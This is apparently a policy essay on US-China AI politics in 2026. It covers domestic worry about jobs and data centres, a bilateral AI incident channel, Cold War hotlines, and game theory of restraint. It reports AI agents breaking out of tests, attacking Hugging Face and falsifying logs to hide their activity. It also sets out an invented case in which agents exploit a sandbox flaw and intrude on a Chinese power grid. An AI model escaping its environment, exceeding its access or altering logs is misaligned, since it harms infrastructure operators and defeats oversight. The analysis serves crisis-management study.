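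The most practical protection came from a labour dispute in Beijing, where an arbitrator ruled that it was unlawful for a company to dismiss someone because AI could now do the job. Chinese law allows dismissal after a major change in circumstances, but the arbitrator reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI and so had to bear the risk. The city's labour bureau publicised the case, and the state news agency Xinhua defended the reasoning. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow layoffs and buy time, but doubts that companies under strong competitive pressure could keep paying workers they no longer need.

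Other official responses addressed the worry itself. In an article on the craze for the AI agent OpenClaw, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily argued that both AI and "technological anxiety" must be controllable. It told online platforms to stop promoting the idea that people who do not use AI will be left behind. A People's Daily commentary in March argued that AI was not taking anyone's job, and described education and lifelong learning as a safety net. None of the schemes it listed would give workers money. Xi has warned against "welfarism" since 2021, which makes generous unemployment support unlikely and reassurance more attractive.

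The Chinese government is also speeding up the change that people fear. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, argues that the AI+ plan could cause trouble if it succeeds, because the faster companies adopt AI, the less time the state has to deal with lost jobs. He thinks graduates from good universities are especially exposed. An official who wants both rapid adoption and social calm has a strong reason to manage how people feel about their prospects.

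A weak labour market may explain much of this even without the Wuhan dispute. The recovery the government promised after the Covid lockdowns never fully reached ordinary wage earners. Young people struggled to find work, and many employees had their pay cut. Officials have their own employment data, so they could have become uneasy without reading social media. But several specialists independently gave Sheehan the Wuhan explanation, and the Party pays close attention to anger that might lead to collective action. The dispute probably showed officials that the weak labour market could become a political problem.

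Chinese leaders mostly tried to calm fear about jobs, and nothing in this sequence suggests that they stirred it up to justify security measures. The worry has not visibly reached diplomacy either. Sheehan reports a rumour that He Lifeng, the vice premier who later led China's side in the AI dialogue with Washington, was personally worried about jobs and had commissioned a study, but the Chinese and US governments left employment out of their AI agreements.

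### Data centres and the "hoax" in the United States

American worry had many more ways to reach officials, including protests, lawsuits, resignations and a national election.

| 2026 | Events and public reaction | Trump and his officials |
|---|---|---|
| April–June | Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws on a huge scale | Trump mentions shared guardrails with China on 15 May; a June executive order seeks earlier sight of new models |
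| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; protests against data centres in 42 states | Officials move towards a loose federal framework for releasing models |
| August | Texas's governor halts hundreds of data centre projects | Trump blames China for much of the opposition |
| 8–14 September | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning; Amodei calls for slower development | Trump calls the fears a "hoax" |
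| 24 September | Summit in Washington | Trump wants to leave AI as it is, but agrees to the incident channel |
| 3–8 November | Republicans lose Congress; dozens of towns restrict data centres | Trump says he does not "mind guardrails" |
| Mid-November | Outages hit air travel, banks and the National Security Agency | The White House replaces its cyber director |
| 20 November | Trump is back from Shenzhen | He announces "joint guardrails" |

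#### The revolt over data centres

On 18 July, Humans First, a group co-founded by a former organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement, held 142 protests. Texas, a Republican stronghold, had the most, with 18, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which cited the South China Morning Post. Residents objected to higher electricity prices, noise, and the loss of water and farmland.

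Politicians close to these voters gave way to their complaints. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said data-centre developers deserved the backlash they had met. Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, had welcomed data centres but then began to criticise them. Developers shelved or cancelled dozens of projects worth about $150 billion, ifeng reported, citing the Financial Times.

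Trump made some concessions too. The White House got technology companies to sign a voluntary pledge to protect households from higher power prices. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, Trump also made data centres pay an energy dividend to local communities.

But he also attacked the opponents. On 4 August he told Fox News that China was spending heavily to discourage data centre construction. On 31 August he wrote that communities without data centres would end up "backwards and poor" and that China "could not be happier" with the movement, according to The Straits Times' *China 'could not be happier'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance told reporters the same day that probably 99 percent of the backlash came from places where a data centre meant higher electricity bills.

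Vance's explanation fits what the protesters said, while the evidence for a Chinese campaign was weak. House Republicans had asked for an investigation in June based on two think-tank reports. The investor Kevin O'Leary called two Utah groups agents of China after they opposed his planned data centre, and they sued him for defamation. Chinese accounts may well have spread hostile posts, since a slower American build-out would suit Beijing, but residents could worry about their electricity bills without any foreign propaganda.

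In this dispute, officials treated worry about AI as a threat and tried to weaken it by stirring worry about China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dismissed concern about water as "propaganda by our adversaries", according to Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?*. The article suggests the administration cared so much because Trump was relying on data centre construction and investors' enthusiasm for AI as evidence of a strong economy.

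#### The September warnings

Until September the most visible opposition had been about buildings, but then people inside the leading laboratories began to warn about the technology. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem". Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a coordinated slowdown and state intervention. Two days later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent. These are personal estimates, and other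 researchers' estimates are far lower.

Amodei's essay on slowing down came out on 12 September. Two days later, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Vance thought the companies' request might be a "Trojan horse". That suspicion has some basis, because a large company can often afford rules that would ruin a small competitor, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

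In the same series of posts, Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'*. He was treating researchers who feared extinction and residents worried about power bills as one movement. There was a little truth in this, since the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon were about to appear together to call for "pro-human" AI. Such an alliance could cost Trump votes on both the left and the right.

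Public worry does not always push leaders to act. Trump hardened his position in September, when public attention was high and an election was seven weeks away. He may have thought that few people would vote on AI, or that a falling stock market would hurt him more than a frightened public. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) makes the second argument, noting that pension funds would soon hold shares in the AI companies.

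#### The midterms and the outages

Voters in ten states voted on 45 local measures about data centres on 3 November, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. They approved nearly all the restrictions. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters opposed the data centres and that citizens, not elected officials, had started more than half of the measures.

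The results for Congress are harder to interpret. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Associated Press found that about three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their community but only about a quarter considered the issue decisive, behind corruption and the cost of living, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). A voter can name many major factors, so the share who considered the issue decisive is the better guide to how many votes AI moved. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But in Texas Abbott, who had already halted hundreds of projects, lost to a Democrat who wanted an immediate moratorium. A professor quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) warned against attributing the results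 directly to data centres.

But politicians respond to what they think voters meant. After the vote, Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). In an interview broadcast by CBS on 8 November, Trump said he did not mind guardrails and was open to working on them with Democrats, who would control Congress from January. But he would not accept rules that left the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

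The outages disrupted ordinary life by stopping flights across the country, cutting off email and limiting access to bank accounts. Even some of Trump's allies accused the administration of hiding the cause, according to Associated Press' *White House taps Kirsten Davies as cyber chief after outages rattle Americans* (2026). On 18 November the top intelligence official blamed separate maintenance and technical changes and ruled out a coordinated attack, according to Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the outages to patches for flaws that AI had found. Both accounts can be true, because installing a patch is maintenance. If so, the outages stemmed from the same kind of AI capability that had alarmed officials in the spring.

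Trump announced the joint guardrails two days later, 17 days after the midterms. The timing is consistent with voters pushing him to act, but the content fits poorly because guardrails were not on the ballot. Voters had mostly rejected data centres, and at the same briefing Trump urged communities not to shut them off and threatened to penalise companies that built them abroad, KJZZ reported.

### The case for Mythos and the incidents

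Mythos and the cyber incidents may be enough to explain the shift, without public opinion. On 15 May, on the way home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails (Tech Times, *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks*, 2026). That was two months before the national protests against data centres and almost six months before the election, so his November announcement returned to an idea from the spring. The White House had also organised its response to Mythos and issued the June executive order before the protests. Officials could learn from their briefings that the model was dangerous.

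This explanation is hard to reconcile with the events of September. If the president was responding to incidents, the July attack on Hugging Face should have made him want guardrails more than he had in May. Instead he called the danger a hoax, and ten days later he ruled out any move towards guardrails at the Washington summit, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported from Bloomberg. His officials kept negotiating. Bessent was publicly discussing incident warnings with China six days after the "hoax" posts, and the two governments agreed to the channel that week.

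The incidents therefore explain what Trump's officials did better than what he said. Officials who handled cyber threats moved in one direction from April onwards, while Trump's statements changed with the political situation. He was dismissive while his opponents were campaigning on AI and more open once they had won. Public worry may have affected when he publicly acknowledged what his officials were already doing in private.

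The available evidence is not enough to separate the causes of the November announcement, because the election, the worst outages and the meeting with Xi all fell within 17 days. The remarks in the 8 November interview help a little, since they came before the outages became a national scandal, but they were also a reply to a journalist's question about beating China. Trump's later conduct will be more informative. If fear of another incident moved him, his interest in guardrails should last after the election fades from the news.

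### Two-level games

The political scientist Robert Putnam introduced the idea of a two-level game in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He used "win-set" to mean all the agreements that enough domestic groups, such as legislators, companies and voters, would accept. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap. The idea covers any group whose refusal could wreck a deal, as well as parliaments that formally approve one, so it also applies to countries without competitive elections.

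Suppose the American and Chinese governments are negotiating how soon each must warn the other when one of its companies' AI models finds a dangerous flaw in widely used software. Chinese officials, whose networks are exposed, would accept only a deadline of 30 days or less (the numbers here are invented). American legislators fear that a warning would help Chinese hackers, so they would accept only 60 days or more. No deadline satisfies both, even if the two presidents get on well.

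Then a run of outages frightens American voters, who want flaws repaired quickly everywhere. Their worry leads legislators to accept any deadline of at least 20 days, so the governments can now agree on anything from 20 to 30. A spy scandal then raises fear of the rival, and the legislators insist on at least 45 days. The deal becomes impossible again, although neither president has changed position.

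The outages and the elections, both in November 2026, made guardrails easier for Trump to defend. But Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just resigned after admitting to an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Bessent had pushed for tighter chip controls for months while other advisers resisted, and he got his rule hours before leaving for Asia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry without antagonising China too much.

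Voters have made rules for AI more acceptable, but the legislators they elected in the U.S. midterms may make agreements with Beijing harder. GZERO Media expects the incoming Democrats to take a firmer line on China, and thinks Congress may add export controls to its annual defence bill. *Who Pays for AI After the U.S. Midterm Elections?* (Zhou, 2026) summarises an article by the Chinese analyst Gao Zihao, who expects a return to systematic containment of Chinese technology alongside a limited dialogue on security.

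Putnam also pointed out that a narrow win-set can help a negotiator. A treasury secretary who can truthfully say that Congress would reject a proposal may get better terms, as long as some deal remains possible. But Chinese officials can also follow American politics. The Straits Times' *When China laughs at the US' AI boom* (2026) reports the view that the backlash could slow America's build-out and help China catch up. A Chinese negotiator who believed this would have less reason to make concessions for an agreement to slow down, because American towns might impose part of the delay anyway.

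## The AI incident channel and earlier crisis lines

The AI incident channel is the most practical thing the American and Chinese governments have agreed on about AI, but they have published very little about it. The American fact sheet, quoted by The Korea Times, calls it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Neither that text nor the closely matching Chinese one defines an incident or names an office. Earlier crisis lines offer some guide to whether the channel will work. A few helped rivals avoid clashes, while others went unanswered.

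### What the governments have said

Most of the detail comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 20 September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The next day he told CNBC that he and Vice Premier He Lifeng had agreed on an "incident line". Officials would then discuss protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

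His speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November added little. He described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported, and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

The test changed from a threat to national security in September to seriousness in November. A runaway agent that stops production at a car factory is serious but hardly threatens national security, while the theft of a powerful model could threaten national security before it harmed anyone. Bessent may have meant nothing by the change, but a duty officer deciding whether to wake a minister would need to know which test applies.

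| Question | What officials have said | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | It is "serious", or could threaten national security | Whether near misses, stolen models and deliberate attacks count |
| Who answers? | Bessent and He lead the talks | Which offices keep staff on duty, and whether any are engineers |
| How fast? | Nothing | Whether the deadline is minutes or days, and when the clock starts |
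| What must each side disclose? | Nothing | Whether a warning includes the model's name, its records or the flaw it used |
| What happens next? | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, help, or hold off from retaliating |

Experts have proposed different thresholds for using the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, now of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more messages, which would keep the staff in practice but reveal more about each country's companies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly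 reach both leaders.

Disclosure may be the hardest question to settle, because a useful warning about an AI system nearly always reveals something about what the system can do. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading and that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reported.

### A hypothetical case: agents in a Chinese power company

The following case is invented, but its main elements resemble events of 2026. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the automatic records of what a computer system does.

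At 6 p.m. on a Tuesday in California, an American company is testing several hundred AI agents on software repair. The agents find a flaw in the test environment and use it to reach the internet, where they look for material that might raise their score. One finds a leaked password belonging to a Chinese supplier of grid software. The agents use the password to enter the network of a power company in eastern China, where it is 10 a.m. on Wednesday.

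By noon, the power company's engineers have noticed an unknown user reading files about substations, but the power is still on. The traffic comes from rented servers in the United States and Singapore. At 3 p.m. the report reaches the Ministry of State Security, whose minister warned in September that foreigners could use AI to attack China's infrastructure.

Officials there have good reason to suspect an attack, because an intelligence service preparing for war would also enter a power network quietly, read the plans and leave everything running. In 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of doing this to American power and water systems, and China has accused the US National Security Agency of hacking Chinese institutions.

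If the channel worked, Beijing would now use it to ask whether the intruders were American. It is 2 a.m. in Washington, and nobody knows. The company's staff have gone home, and the agents have altered the logs that might have set off an alarm. If an American officer replied "this is not ours", the reply would be proved wrong by morning, and Beijing would have less reason to believe the next message.

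The company discovers the escape at 8 a.m. on Wednesday in California (midnight in Beijing), fourteen hours after the break-in. Washington can now offer evidence, but no single piece is conclusive.

| What Beijing would want to know | What Washington could offer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents? | The company's name and its server accounts | A spy agency could use a company as cover |
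| Did anyone order the break-in? | The agents' instructions and a record of their steps | The company supplied the records, and the agents altered some |
| What did they touch? | A list of files they opened and commands they gave | The list may be incomplete |
| Is it over? | A shutdown at an agreed minute, which Chinese engineers can watch | Copies may be running elsewhere |

The shutdown is probably the most persuasive offer, because it does not depend on trusting American documents. Chinese engineers would see the intruders stop when Washington said they would. But a government could also switch off agents it had sent deliberately. Washington could show that an accident was likely, but not prove that nobody gave the order. Beijing would have to weigh the evidence against whatever else was happening that week, and during a confrontation over Taiwan it might not be convinced.

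The message could stall first inside the company. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that no US federal law or rule requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and that the companies' agreement with the White House sets no deadline for reporting them. Lawyers might advise the company to investigate before telling anyone. Bessent has publicly held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so executives would expect trouble if they admitted to another.

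The exchange could stall again in Washington. The government would have to check that no American spy was in the same Chinese network, and an intelligence agency might refuse to tell the officer on the line. Other officials might object to sending China a frontier model's records, which would show how the model got into the network. By the time officials agreed on a text, Chinese engineers could have disconnected part of the grid as a precaution.

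In Beijing, the office that received the message might lack the authority to act on it. Delo describes Chinese oversight of AI as spread among the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency and others. Security officials might read an American admission as proof of guilt, and Beijing might not want to confirm what had happened. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, points to how China behaved during Covid-19. That record suggests it would "shut the door rather than share what happened" after a major AI incident, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

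If the message got through, engineers would still need to clean the network. In an encouraging example from July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. The Tribune reported that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work.

The case would be harder if the countries were reversed. Many leading Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them. If agents built on one entered an American hospital's network, the developer might have no records of them, and Beijing might not know who was responsible.

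### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Crisis lines between rivals began after a communication delay during the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. They chose teleprinters over telephones so that each leader would read an exact text and have time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour so that they would find any fault before a crisis.

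The leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled that the line ended at the Pentagon and that he had to have it extended to the White House that morning. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were flying towards the area.

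That message is probably the closest Cold War parallel to a warning about runaway agents, since Johnson was explaining a movement that the Soviets might have mistaken for an attack. But he knew where the aircraft were going because their pilots were following orders, and Soviet forces nearby could see for themselves. A president whose country's agents had escaped could not assure the other government of where they were going, or that it would be able to check.

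A hotline can correct a misunderstanding, but it has little effect on a government that understands the situation and is lying about it. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter used the Washington–Moscow hotline to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, though Soviet forces had just killed that government's leader.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

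The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more ordinary danger, accidents between American and Soviet warships that had been shadowing each other at close range. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Officers feared that a captain might open fire after such an accident.

The two navies agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, would not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles, and would use set signals to announce what they were doing. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and senior officers met every year to go through the incidents one by one. Neither side gave up any ships or accepted inspections.

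American officials counted more than a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about forty a year by the early 1980s. The easing of tension in the 1970s may explain some of the fall. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad, which suggests both found the agreement useful. The agreement did not prevent a deliberate act in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

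Unlike the AI channel, the agreement set rules for captains to follow before anything went wrong, so there were fewer accidents to explain. An equivalent for AI might require developers to run dangerous tests on computers with no internet connection and to mark their agents' network traffic with a contact address. The first rule would matter more, because an escaped agent that falsifies logs could also remove the mark.

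### American and Chinese lines that went unanswered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a defence line since 2008. Both have a much worse record than the Moscow line. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, found that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Calls went unanswered again in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the death.

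China left the defence line unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The Pentagon said Beijing refused a call between the defence ministers on the day an American fighter shot down the balloon. The line is also slow by design, because officials must arrange calls 48 hours in advance, according to Elmgren and Koh.

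Several explanations fit these cases. Chinese officials may have had no agreed position, and an officer who answers without one takes a personal risk. They may also have refused calls to show anger. And China has objected to crisis arrangements that might make American patrols near its coast safer and therefore more frequent, because it wants the patrols to stop. Whatever the reason, unanswered calls leave misunderstandings uncorrected, and Swaine (2024) warned in *Avoiding the Abyss*, a study of crisis management between the two countries, that misunderstandings can fuel "needless escalation".

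The third explanation gives some hope for an AI channel. Washington does not want to release AI agents into Chinese networks, so a line that makes such accidents less dangerous would not protect a practice that Beijing resents. The other two explanations would apply equally to AI. In the hypothetical case, though, China would be the side with questions, so it would have a stronger reason to answer than in 2023, when the balloon was its own.

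### The 2015 cyber agreement

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to create a hotline for requests that got stuck. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so it would not have covered the theft of more than 20 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, which Washington had disclosed that summer.

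The American security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and prosecuting corruption within them. Some groups may also have become better at hiding.

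The restraint did not last either. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts against American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was violating the agreement, although attacks were still far fewer than before it. A month later American prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security.

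The 2015 agreement probably helped keep commercial hacking down for a year or two, when China also had other reasons for restraint. Pressure mattered too, since American officials had signaled before Xi's visit that they were preparing sanctions. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*, a Reuters report from May 2026, lists a similar commitment on AI-enabled attacks among analysts' suggestions. Private security companies could see enough break-ins to judge whether the 2015 agreement was holding. They would find it much harder to judge whether an incident channel was working, because an unreported accident may leave no trace that outsiders can find.

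### Proposals for the design

The most detailed proposal comes from Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group. They published it after the Beijing summit and before the two governments agreed on the channel. They propose a voluntary line between civilian agencies that would carry technical facts but not blame or intelligence. The State Department would run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On the Chinese end, the foreign ministry might work with the cyberspace regulator. Staff would exchange routine information between emergencies to keep the line in use.

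They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. In the power company case, the agents had read files but damaged nothing, so the break-in might not qualify until it caused a power cut, and Beijing would want to ask about it much earlier.

Elmgren and Koh would also send clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. That makes sense once investigators know what happened, but in the first hours they are still trying to determine whether the act was hostile. The rule would work better if either side could use the incident channel to ask about any intrusion and move the matter elsewhere later.

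They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military lines. But the calls that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 were made on the leaders' line, which is not military, so civilian control offers less protection than they hope. Weekly contact between technical staff might offer more. Trade and finance officials currently handle the subject. In May China suggested that Bessent and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, lead the talks. Republic World noted that neither official's agency specialises in AI.

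Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, suggested a "no-blame" hotline for suspected AI incidents. American pilots have a similar arrangement. They can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without penalty, so investigators learn about dangers before they cause a crash. A no-blame line would make it easier for Washington to admit in the first hour that the agents might be American.

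Bessent's insistence on holding companies responsible is in tension with encouraging warnings. Both aims could be met if the governments agreed not to use a warning as evidence of an attack, while American courts still decided whether the company was liable. But the company would be slow to provide facts that might end up in a lawsuit, unless Congress protected prompt reports, as the aviation system does.

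Other proposals would add institutions to support the line. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, want a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange information, set notification procedures and review each incident. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The review is a good idea, and the annual naval meetings with the Soviet Union are evidence for it. The 1998 agreement is a less reassuring model, because China cancelled its meetings after Pelosi's visit and did not resume them until 2024.

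Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on crisis communications, called for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly in *Before the first AI crisis*. According to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*, a team there has also adapted the methods intelligence agencies use to detect an approaching war to look for early signs of loss of control over AI. If both governments watched for the same signs, their officials would have something to discuss even when there was no crisis.

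A 2024 article in the legal publication Lawfare suggested that an AI hotline could build on existing US–China crisis lines. In one scenario, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US government wants to tell the Chinese armed forces that the drone's behaviour is unintended. The purely civilian line that Elmgren and Koh propose would be a poor fit for that case. The memorandum on military crisis communication that China announced in September might cover it, but neither government has said whether the memorandum would include AI.

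### The objection that a channel only looks like control

Critics worry that a hotline lets leaders appear to be dealing with a danger while companies carry on as before. Jeffrey Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment came close to this argument after the September summit. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), he wrote that the meeting might be remembered as a fatal blunder because the two governments and the industry chose "ceremony over action".

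The objection is partly right. A channel does not make an escape less likely, and a president who can point to one may find it easier to resist rules on testing. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported doubts about whether the two sides would use the system. An unreliable line could be worse than none. If Beijing asked about the power company and got no reply on a line meant for such questions, officials there might take the silence as an admission.

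But the objection that a crisis line displaces harder agreements assumes that the governments would otherwise have done something stronger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel, according to VOA, that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. The history of the first hotline also gives the objection little support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than two months after the hotline agreement. Negotiators had been working on the treaty for years, so the hotline did not cause it, but it did not remove the pressure to reach one either.

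### When companies run the systems

Cold War agreements covered machines that governments owned. A Soviet captain who rammed an American ship had to report it to an admiral, who reported to the minister responsible for explaining it if necessary. Engineers at an AI company have no such duty to report to their government. VOA quoted Triolo's view that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

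The American gap is mainly in law and funding. Delo reports that bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's institute has nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers.

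China has more power over its companies but has trouble using it. According to Delo, some Chinese agencies lack technical skills, and many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs. Beijing has sent officials from the cyberspace regulator and the planning agency to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. Through those visits, Beijing might learn of an escape earlier than Washington would.

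Elmgren and Koh think the governments should open the line before they have good domestic reporting, because that reporting may take too long to develop. That seems right, since a government with poor information can still use the line to ask a question. But the hypothetical case suggests that a reporting law would save more time than a faster line. The agents were in the network for fourteen hours before the company noticed them, and a legal duty to monitor tests and report escapes would shorten both that delay and the delay in reporting the escape.

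A column in The Korea Times called for direct channels between the two countries' companies and researchers. In the power company case, a call between engineers might have stopped the intrusion hours before the governments agreed on a text. National computer emergency teams, which many countries set up from the late 1980s onwards, already pass technical warnings directly to their foreign counterparts. However, American AI companies would hesitate to share records with an industry that their government accuses of copying their models. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

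Some Cold War practices need no changes to work with private companies. Officials can still send written messages, test the line daily and keep the same experts in their posts for years. Each government also has an escape from last summer to explain, since OpenAI's agents broke out in July and China's Kimi K3 in August. Officials could start by exchanging short technical accounts of these incidents, which would show who answers at each end and how much they are willing to disclose.

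## Whether rivals can agree to limit AI

The incident channel would let Washington and Beijing warn each other about accidents without restricting what either could build. Under a limit on AI, each government would have to choose not to build systems that it could, and believe that the other was doing the same.

### A race with two players

Suppose two rival states must each choose between restraint, which means keeping AI development below an agreed limit, and racing, which means building as fast as possible. Neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers in the table are invented and show how good each outcome is for each state, with the American number first.

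| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 3 points by restraining and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better in both cases, so an American president would not need to know China's plans to choose it. A Chinese leader who reasoned the same way would also race, and each country would end up with 1 point when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the treaty whether or not the other keeps it.

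Racing might also endanger both countries by producing AI agents that escape and shut down power grids on both sides of the Pacific. In this example, the expected harm, meaning the chance of such an accident multiplied by the harm it would do, is a loss of 2 points for each country whenever at least one of them races.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
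| **United States races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Racing is no longer always the better choice for the United States. If China shows restraint, the United States gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If China races, the risk of an accident exists anyway, and the United States gets −2 by showing restraint and −1 by racing. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China showing restraint. The expected payoff is then 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2 for restraint and 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 for racing, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half.

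This is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though each could leave and catch a hare alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the real contest between states is also a trust dilemma, because a race increases the dangers of advanced AI and cooperation reduces them for everyone.

The larger the shared loss from an accident, the less trust the two sides need. If the loss is *c* points, restraint is the better choice when *p*, the chance that the other side complies, is above 1/*c*. With a loss of 4, that chance must be above one in four, and with a loss of 1 or less, no amount of trust is enough. Diplomats can therefore try to change each side's beliefs about how likely the other is to comply and how bad an accident would be.

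The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing country added 2 points of expected loss, a country whose rival raced would get −2 by restraining and −3 by racing, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

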